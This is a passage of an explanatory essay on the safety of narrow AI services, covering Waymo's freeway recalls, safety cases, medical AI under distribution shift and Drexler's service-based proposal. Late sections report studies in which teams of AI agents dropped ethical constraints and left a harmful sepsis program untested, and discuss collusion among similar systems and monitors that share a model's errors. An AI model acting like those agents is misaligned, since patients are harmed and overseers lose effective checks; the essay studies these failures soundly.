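The human figure is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction varied by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Separately, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles. It concluded that the cars crash less often than people do (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

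This is strong evidence about the streets where the cars have mostly driven. But Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because it did not yet have enough freeway miles for a statistical analysis, and none of the cities had much snow. A company must decide whether to send driverless cars onto freeways before it has any driverless freeway miles, so it has to rely partly on other evidence, such as simulation. In the shift bound, freeways were a part of *q* that the large record on city streets could do little to reduce.

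### Closed lanes

Waymo first had trouble with freeway construction in April 2026, when six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, according to its recall filing with the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction.

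According to the filing, this happened because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles was a software update that made the cars better at recognising construction zones, changed their priorities, and made them slow down if they might be in such a zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

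The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, another car tried to pass police who were holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

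Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November. Each appears to have covered the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

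None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, so a comparison of injury crashes would not include them, even though they could have killed a construction worker. It is also unclear whether the June update made such incidents rarer, because that depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they encountered before and after the update.

The DMV's restriction will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Eleven incidents occurred in 40 days. If incidents were independent and the cars drove as much on freeways as before, Waymo would need about 109 days without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that. Three cars entered the same closure, so the incidents were clearly not independent, and the real requirement would be larger. Waymo can't collect that evidence on California's freeways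 while the restriction lasts.

### Recognising a condition in time

An operating condition is useful only if the system can check it in time to act on it. Waymo can enforce "no freeways" with a map. "No closed freeway lanes" is a much narrower restriction, but the car may have to recognise the closure from cones and signs while approaching at speed.

| Situation | What the company can know beforehand | What the car may have to recognise on the road |
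|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Its position on the map | Nothing more |
| Flooded road | Places and weather with a higher risk | Water too deep to cross |
| Planned construction | The announced place and time | Where the closure actually begins |
| Unannounced closure | Nothing | Signs, cones and barriers |
| Police directing traffic | Usually nothing | Hand signals |

Removing freeways altogether is like rejecting every photograph from the spare camera. Both replace a condition the system can't check reliably with a broader one it can. The drawback is also similar, because passengers lose many trips that would have gone well.

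Better information can reduce the number of situations a car has to recognize on its own. Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned construction zones. Under rules for driverless vehicles that California approved in April 2026, emergency officials can now send companies a temporary zone that their cars may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. The restriction only helps once an official has declared the zone and the message has reached the cars.

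A system can also recognise a condition and still do the wrong thing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus but then moved on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. A test that measured only whether the cars detected water and school buses could have missed both faults.

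### When stopping is dangerous

The retinal service can refuse a photograph fairly safely. The patient waits longer, which can matter if the disease is advanced, but the refusal creates no immediate danger. A car that stops in a freeway lane, however, may be hit from behind, and one that pulls over in a construction zone may block the workers or an ambulance. The car therefore needs a safe action for each place where it might detect that it has left its operating conditions.

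Waymo's crash data include crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo car that has stopped in the road. Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with other vehicles that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. This 48% reduction is the smallest among the types of injury crash Waymo lists. The data do not show how many of the Waymo cars had stopped unexpectedly, or which vehicle hit the other.

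The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data on human drivers leave out vehicles that weren't touched too. If a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo taxi and hit a cyclist, the crash would not count against Waymo. This exclusion makes the comparison fairer, but it means the data can't fully show whether stopping is safe.

Waymo's cars can also contact a person for more information about an unusual situation, and the June changes allowed more of this help for cars that had entered a freeway construction zone. But the car still has to do something safe while it waits for an answer, and it is not always allowed to wait in place. Under California's new rules, a driverless car that is already in an area when officials restrict it has to leave, so it must be able to drive out through the conditions that led them to close the area.

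## What must a safety case for a specialized system show?

A gate and a safe fallback support only two of the claims in a safety case. For the retinal service, the whole argument is a chain of six:

| Claim | Evidence the clinic could offer | How a shift can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions are stated | A list of permitted patients, cameras, operators and grading rules, checked by specialists | Something that nobody listed changes, such as the lighting in the room |
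| The test data represent those conditions | Counts of test photographs by camera and patient group | New sites bring in a different mix of patients |
| Performance is adequate for every group | Error rates with upper bounds, calculated for each group | One group does worse while the average stays the same |
| The service notices departures | The gate's catch rate on kinds of case left out of its development | A new kind of case looks familiar to the gate |
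| The response to a departure is safe | Records of how many referred patients saw a specialist, and how soon | Rejections rise until the specialists cannot keep up |
| Monitoring catches later changes | Regular regrading of a sample, and new tests after every update | Correct answers arrive too late to help |

One claim can sometimes make up for the failure of another. If the test photographs leave out the spare camera, patients are still safe as long as the gate rejects that camera's photographs and a specialist sees those patients. But doubts about the claims add up, so an assessor who is 95% sure of each of the six can conclude only that the chance of all six being true is at least 70%.

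Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Other industries followed, often after disasters of their own. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that little firm evidence shows safety cases make systems safer. They also acknowledge that writing safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, a criticism that a review made after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

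### From a hazard to a test

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, turns much of this chain into a six-stage procedure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a hypothetical self-driving car that has to stop at stop signs.

The developers first work out how fast the car may be going and how much distance it needs to brake. From this they conclude that it must detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. Next they decide what data the model needs, train it, and test it on data kept apart from development. Finally, they repeat the tests on the car's own computer, because shrinking a model to fit cheaper hardware can make it less accurate.

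The wording of such a requirement matters because, if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could reach 95% while failing to detect one sign in twenty in any frame.

The example lists six things that could affect the detector: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign, and how much of the sign is hidden. With three or four levels of each, there are 1,728 combinations, and the developers need images of every one that can occur. To show that the detector misses no more than 5% of signs in each combination, they would need 59 independent tests per combination without a miss, or about 102,000 tests in total.

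The available data also differ from the conditions of use. The car will drive in the UK, but the images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that don't exist on British roads. The images also come from a different camera, which the developers accept because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable. Tang's results with two makes of retinal camera are a reason to ask for more evidence. The developers add synthetic images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones, so the safety argument depends partly on how realistic the synthetic rain is.

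AMLAS recommends filling the final test set with difficult but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. These cases help testers find faults, but the test set no longer matches the mix of cases the system meets in use. To estimate the failure rate in use, testers have to reweight the results or test a separate random sample.

### The right failures, in every group

A model can score well on average and still regularly do something dangerous. Habli and colleagues describe an experimental system that recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Sudden changes of dose can seriously harm these patients. Clinicians made large changes in 3% of the cases studied, while the system recommended them in 35% of the same cases. Its developers changed the model's inputs and penalised large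 changes during training, which cut the figure to 8%.

The developers found this problem because they had asked in advance how the system could hurt a patient. In the safety case, they would still have to justify the 8% rate, which is nearly three times the clinicians' rate.

Safety is harder to show for small groups of patients. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) on the past records of 115,973 women in the UK. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women who received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The researchers found no systematic disparities between groups.

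The study included only 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity. In that group, the AI's detection rate could plausibly have been anywhere from equal to the human reader's to 16 percentage points lower. About 1.7% of all women in the study had cancer, so a group of this size would include only about 20 cases. Even a study of more than 100,000 people may therefore be too small to support a claim about every group.

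### A trial of the whole service

A Swedish trial provides much stronger evidence than a test on past records. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancer.

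Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both kinds of screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The detection rate was consistently higher with AI across ages and breast densities. For women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives rates of 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. AI did not improve detection of in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

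The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. But the researchers did rule out an increase of 20% or more, as they had set out to do.

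This evidence is so useful for a safety case because it includes interval cancers, some of which screening missed. Missed cancers are the errors a screening service is least likely to hear about. The retinal clinic could collect similar evidence by following up the patients it sends home.

The evidence applies to one version of the software, used in a particular way by Swedish radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). The newer version looks better, but the Swedish trial did not test it. In that trial, only mammograms with the highest score went to a second radiologist, so an update would change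 which women get a second reading.

The trial also did not compare specialist models with broadly pretrained ones. It supports narrow use of AI, with radiologists reading every mammogram.

### An outdated threshold

Kelly and colleagues went on to run Google's AI at 12 screening sites in London, without letting its results affect anyone's care. They had chosen the threshold for recalling a woman for more tests using mammograms from 2016. By 2023, when they ran the system, that threshold was far too low:

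| | AI, original threshold | First human reader, same period | AI, adjusted threshold | First human reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate, service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Recall rate, service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AI ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as it had on the old records, with an AUROC of 0.98 both times, so only the threshold had to change. There had been a warning sign in the old records, where the AI recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer scanner and 6.3% of those whose mammograms came from an older scanner by the same manufacturer.

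The researchers noticed the problem within about two weeks because a recall rate is easy to monitor. They could calculate it without knowing which women had cancer. For the same reason, a rise in the rate is ambiguous. The rate would also rise if more women had cancer, and raising the threshold would then be a mistake.

Missed cancers take much longer to count. Only 73 of the 9,266 women in the London study had a cancer detected at screening. If the AI had flagged 90% of those, the margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points either way. The calculation would also still leave out cancers that nobody had found. The study of past records included such cancers only because it covered 39 months of follow-up. In that time, a clinic may replace both its scanner and its software.

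In the London study, the AI could not process every mammogram, so a human second reader still had to be available as a fallback. A screening programme that dismissed its second readers to save money would lose that fallback.

### A sepsis model that did not transfer

Epic, a US company that supplies electronic health records to hospitals, built a model into its software for the one narrow task of warning staff about patients who might have sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on studies at three sites.

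Outside researchers found much lower scores. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three of their studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an average of 0.65. The results varied far more than chance could explain, so even this average is a poor guide to how the model performs at any particular hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, where the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is as good as Epic had reported.

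Epic's figures may have been accurate for its three sites, but the claim that those sites represented the other hospitals that would use the model did not hold. We cannot tell from these scores whether the cause was a difference in patients, record-keeping or how researchers defined sepsis.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff received many false alarms. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients and notes that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without doing so.

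### What the rules require

Several standards and laws already contain parts of this chain, and they all tie the evidence to a stated use.

UL 4600 is a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL explains that the developer must make a credible argument that the vehicle will detect relevant objects within its operational design domain, but the standard does not prescribe particular sensors. The third edition extended the standard to self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Underwriters Laboratories describes the standard's requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so a company could meet all of them and still have a weak argument.

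EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, expects evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether tests cover abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift after launch. EASA also warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough, because that person also needs training, suitable alerts and a workable way to take over.

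Much of this framework is still in draft. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It published a draft of its latest technical guidance in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its data and model.

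The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. A company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The stated use therefore matters more than how broadly the model was trained.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly authorises medical devices for an intended use. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a model. The plan must describe the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the intended use stays the same. This helps with planned updates, but a hospital can still buy a new scanner or serve a different group of patients, and monitoring has to detect those changes.

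### Two safety cases for the same clinic

Suppose the retinal clinic can choose between a specialist model trained from scratch and a general image-and-text model fine-tuned on the same photographs. Both may answer only "refer" or "screen again", and both pass the same 30,000 tests. Their safety cases would still differ:

| Claim | Specialist model | Fine-tuned general model |
|---|---|---|
| We know what the model learned from | The developer can list every camera and patient group | The developer knows the fine-tuning data, but the supplier may not disclose the rest |
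| It works in the tested conditions | Supported by the 30,000 tests | Supported equally well by the same tests |
| It tolerates new conditions | Usually harder to support | Usually easier, but only tests of the fine-tuned version count |
| Its other abilities cannot cause harm | It has almost none | Depends on limits to its outputs and access |
| It will stay the same | Easy if the clinic controls updates | Easy with a fixed copy, hard if the supplier updates a hosted model |

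Undisclosed training data weakens more than one part of the general model's safety case. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) lists a check that operating conditions match the training distribution among aviation's needs. A developer can attempt this check for a specialized system, but without access to the general model's training data, the clinic would have to treat the conditions in its own tests as the familiar ones.

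AMLAS allows developers to build on an existing network. In the stop-sign example, they start with a network already trained to interpret road scenes for a self-driving truck, and argue that a car encounters similar scenes. Developers cannot make such a specific argument about a model trained on a large part of the web. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for conventional systems such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. In *What's Your Context* (2025), Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn that assurance methods that rely on a specific context can be inadequate for general-purpose AI.

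The general model's other abilities need a separate argument. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the safety of a system in its context of use, and "upstream" for dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make bombs. Habli and colleagues provide a template for each kind of argument, and link the two when a model with a specific purpose builds on a general one. In the general template, a developer can argue either that an ability cannot cause unacceptable harm or that controls reduce the risk.

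The developer can argue that the specialized model is incapable of such harm because it learned only to grade photographs. The argument for the general model has to rest on controls, such as the software that accepts only the two permitted answers, and on tests of how the model chooses between those answers.

A model's stability depends more on who controls its updates than on how broadly it was trained. The mammography software from the Swedish trial changed between versions even though it has a single purpose. Suppose the clinic sees 30,000 patients a year and uses a hosted model that the supplier replaces every three months. Each version then meets only 7,500 new patients, so a record of no failures would bound its failure rate at 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 10,000. The clinic can easily test each new version on its old photographs, but those come from past patients and cameras. A fixed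 copy of the model would avoid the problem, whether the model is general or specialised.

The specialized model has the simpler safety case in a single clinic with one approved camera. The weakest claim in that safety case, that the model tolerates new conditions, matters less there because a rule can reject photographs from any other camera. The claim matters much more in mobile vans with assorted cameras. The general model may be the better choice there if it does well in tests on those cameras, the operator keeps a fixed copy, and software limits it to the two answers. If the operator also let it book appointments or search patients' files, the safety case would need new evidence about how the model uses that access.

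## Does reliability survive when narrow services are combined?

Proposals for comprehensive AI services need many services to work together, and small error rates add up quickly. If a job takes twenty steps, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all twenty succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

or about 82%. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 cases.

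The amount of testing grows more slowly than this suggests. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs of the whole job bound its failure rate at 1%. If the steps fail independently, 300 clean tests of each service give the same bound, because passing all of them is as likely as completing 300 clean runs of the whole job. This favours separate services, since a service that appears in ten jobs may need testing only once. But the calculation also assumes that each service's test inputs match what the previous service will send it.

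### Shared errors and checks

In practice, failures are rarely independent. Suppose a job needs all twenty of its services to work, and each fails on 1% of cases. The job succeeds 99% of the time if they all fail on the same 1%, such as the blurriest photographs, but only 80% of the time if their failures never overlap. Shared weaknesses therefore make such a job more reliable.

Combining services raises reliability when one service checks another. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the errors at each step and the system corrects them. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the twenty-step job succeeds about 98% of the time. If the checker runs on the same base model as the services it checks, and catches only 40% of their errors because it tends to make the same ones, the job succeeds about 89% of the time. A developer who had tested the checker on another model's errors might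 still expect 98%.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how similarly copies of a model can behave. Groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B, and could complete all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent almost none to A. None of these groups completed all eight jobs. When the researchers mixed the same numbers within groups, the total share of requests to A hardly changed, but nine groups completed every job. The experiment varied the numbers the agents saw rather than the model they ran on, so it doesn't measure how many errors different models share.

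### One update, three services

Combining services also creates a new source of distribution shift, because one service's output becomes another's input. Suppose the clinic divides its screening among three services. The first cleans up each photograph, the second gives it a disease score from 0 to 100, and the third books an urgent appointment for anyone who scores at least 60. Each month, 50 patients need an urgent appointment, and 45 of them score at least 60.

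The developer of the clean-up service then releases an update that removes more noise. Specialists prefer the new pictures, so the update passes its own tests. But it also smooths away some tiny haemorrhages, and only 35 of the 50 patients now score 60 or more.

This is an acquisition shift for the scoring model, much like a new camera, and a concept shift for the booking service. A score of 55 used to mean that urgent disease was unlikely, but some patients who now score 55 would previously have scored 70. The scoring model still does well on its old held-out test, which contains photographs processed by the old clean-up software, and the booking service still follows its rule perfectly. Only a test that runs from the camera to the appointment would reveal the ten extra missed patients.

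An input gate that rejects poor photographs would let these through because they look unusually clean. A simple check of the software version would catch the change. The clinic could then run stored, unprocessed photographs through all three services before accepting the update. Keeping the services separate helps because an engineer can compare the photographs before and after clean-up and find the fault.

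But this work grows with the number of services. If a job used twenty of them and each developer released an update every three months, the clinic would face 80 updates a year. Re-establishing the 1% bound after each update would take 24,000 new graded cases a year.

### Cases that fall between services

A retinal photograph sometimes shows a swollen optic nerve, which can be a sign of dangerous pressure in the brain. A service that grades diabetic retinopathy might correctly find no retinopathy and tell the patient to come back next year. The clinic might also have an excellent neurology service, but that service can't help if nobody sends it the case.

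Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. Software would represent every task and service as a long list of numbers, and give each task to the service with the most similar list. Alibaba already uses this kind of matching among billions of items and customers to recommend products. Tasks that no existing service covered would go to a slower service that develops new services.

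However, every task has a nearest service, so the software also has to detect when that service is unsuitable. Input gates face the same problem and can fail in the same way as the distance check that couldn't tell dogs from cats. The photograph of the swollen nerve closely resembles the retinopathy service's ordinary inputs because it comes from the usual camera and shows the same part of the body.

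A coordinator that assigns unusual tasks needs broad competence, and its operating conditions are hard to state because it must deal with whatever arrives. Suppose 98% of tasks are familiar, and the coordinator correctly assigns 99.9% of those but only 70% of the rest. It then misassigns about 0.7% of all tasks, and about six in seven of its mistakes involve unfamiliar ones. Those mistakes would remain even if every service were perfect, so assuring the coordinator becomes much of the work of assuring the system.

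### Drexler's replies

Drexler argues that coordination is a set of bounded tasks, such as consulting users, choosing services, supplying resources and monitoring quality, none of which requires a system with open-ended goals. He adds that managers need only limited knowledge of the work they coordinate. For example, someone can run a chemical company without being an expert in organic chemistry, finance and mechanical engineering.

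This is a good reply to the worry that a coordinator must be a dangerous agent, but it is less convincing about unusual cases. A coordinator doesn't need the specialist skills of the services it manages, but some part of the system has to recognise when a case needs those skills, just as someone at a hospital's front desk has to recognise a stroke.

Drexler's other safeguard is competition. Several systems would propose answers and others would criticise them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception. He expects collusion to be easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can see each other's actions, and much harder among many different systems that each make one decision with different information.

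Copies of one model in different roles would not provide that variety, and they could miss the same honest mistakes even if they never colluded. Giving every critic a veto can also block many good proposals. If ten critics each wrongly object to 5% of good proposals, and their errors are independent, together they block about 40% of them.

In a later essay, Drexler developed these ideas into the "open agency" model. Generative models propose a variety of plans, and separate critics help people choose among them. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors check the results. People can often read the plans that pass between systems, and critics can reject any that are poorly explained.

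Drexler stresses that this design divides roles rather than competence, and that large general models could fill any or all of the roles. A broadly capable coordinator is therefore no longer a problem for the proposal. But the design loses the protection of components with narrow knowledge, and relies instead on the roles being truly separate. Drexler's 2019 report already acknowledged that interactions among services might produce harmful, agent-like behaviour, and called for further study of how to avoid it.

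### Ngo's and Shah's objections

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) argues that Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly into subtasks, and uses the essay itself as an example. Writing it required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revising that impression, and drawing on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Ngo accepts that advanced AI might be modular, but expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to outperform those whose parts do jobs people can name and understand.

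Ngo also worries about the overseer that combines the services. It would need broad knowledge and might have to carry out plans over long periods, so it could use the other services to pursue goals of its own. Ngo guesses that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether an overseer built that way could compete.

Rohin Shah raised a related objection in a summary of Drexler's report. Shah expected services to arrive before a single general agent, because structured systems need less computing power. But networks trained end to end, from raw input to final answer, had already overtaken structured systems in computer vision and language. Shah therefore expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once developers could build one.

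In his report, Drexler asked what it would mean to train one system end to end for every task. He thought it implausible that a single system trained by reinforcement learning would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

Shah's prediction has been more accurate about how developers would train models, since they now build many services on a single general model.

The evidence about dividing up work is more mixed. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that coding tools now come with teams of agents that share a task list, and that OpenAI used a large number of agents to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. It also cites research in which a single agent often matched a team of identical agents, and coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Ngo's objection therefore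 seems right for some tasks and wrong for others. The successful teams support dividing work into roles, but they don't show that each role needs a model with narrow knowledge.

### Specialists that report to a general model

*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of narrow components. It combined GPT-4o with two specialist medical models, one for reports of heart ultrasound scans and one for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Each specialist wrote a short diagnosis with a confidence score, and GPT-4o used these to predict whether a patient would be admitted to hospital, why, and how severe the illness would be.

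On 613 cases, mainly from one institution, the average AUROC over the three tasks was:

| System | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.671 |
| With the electrocardiogram specialist | 0.734 |
| With the ultrasound specialist | 0.752 |
| With both | 0.798 |

The specialists helped, and they complemented each other. When the researchers kept the specialists but replaced GPT-4o with each of five other general models in turn, the average ranged from 0.764 to 0.791. GPT-4o is now old, so a current model might gain less from the specialists.

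The system referred 114 cases (18.6%) to a clinician because their uncertainty scores were too high, and it did better on the cases it kept. But one of the score's three parts depends only on the more confident specialist, so a confident but wrong specialist can make a case look safer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this confidence reflects how predictable the specialist's wording is, rather than whether the diagnosis is correct.

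The system also weights each specialist's report by its confidence and its disagreement with the others. With only two specialists, the disagreement is the same for both, so the weights depend on confidence alone. If an update made one specialist more confident without making it more accurate, GPT-4o would receive a note to trust that specialist more. A test of the specialist's diagnoses alone could miss this shift in confidence.

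Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Generalist*, combined the two kinds of model differently, by training a single network both to outline organs and tumours, as a specialist model would, and to match CT scans with written reports. Its average AUROC for 54 abdominal diseases was 0.901, compared with 0.849 for the best general model without the specialist training. It also beat specialist models on several tumour tests.

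This result fits Shah's objection, because specialist training was valuable but didn't require a separate service. However, Zhang and colleagues compared their network with other single models, not with a chain of separate specialists. The network still produces outlines that an evaluator can inspect, so combining the training left at least one way to check the parts.

### Teams that build something together

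Other studies test whether the parts of a system preserve the whole system's goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical standards. Agents that worked on one part of a problem tended to drop ethical constraints that applied to the whole problem, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

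In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

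With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. A model's gap on the sepsis task poorly predicted its gap on other tasks. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

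The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the five models, and how much of the improvement remained after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours:

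| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Remaining after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The written specification seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

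A Claude model identified these behaviours from the transcripts, and the statistical analysis cannot prove that they caused the gap. The score also measures how the agents balanced two incompatible goals, so a lower score does not necessarily mean they were less skilled.

### Teams that serve different people

Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents, each working for a different user but sharing a resource, with a single coordinator that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four settings, including one where researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. Teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

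In a simulated clinic, each agent tried to get an urgent appointment for one patient. When the relevant facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70% of patients and the coordinator for 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so lack of information was usually not the problem.

In a setting where agents placed group orders and bookings, messages often arrived too late. The agent that completed the order was sent the key request in at least 94% of cases, but had it available when it acted in only 47% to 67%.

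The best remedy depended on the setting. A team leader helped agents share the computing budget, and smaller teams with a leader told to put the most valuable work first beat the coordinator. But letting only a leader complete orders worked no better than trying again. A software rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for another attempt without the rule. Engineers can test such a rule separately from the model, just as they can test the clinic's rule about cameras.

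In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%. Only the teams received those instructions, so this comparison doesn't show that they would beat a coordinator with equally good instructions.

The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together* are general models in assigned roles, not narrow specialists, so we can't infer much from the size of the gaps about how a chain of retinal, scoring and booking services would perform. A retinal service can't ignore a message from a colleague or decide that patient safety is someone else's job, but it also can't notice that the booking service is turning away patients who need treatment. In a chain made only of narrow services, engineers would have to assign a person, or another system that monitors the whole chain, to catch such problems.
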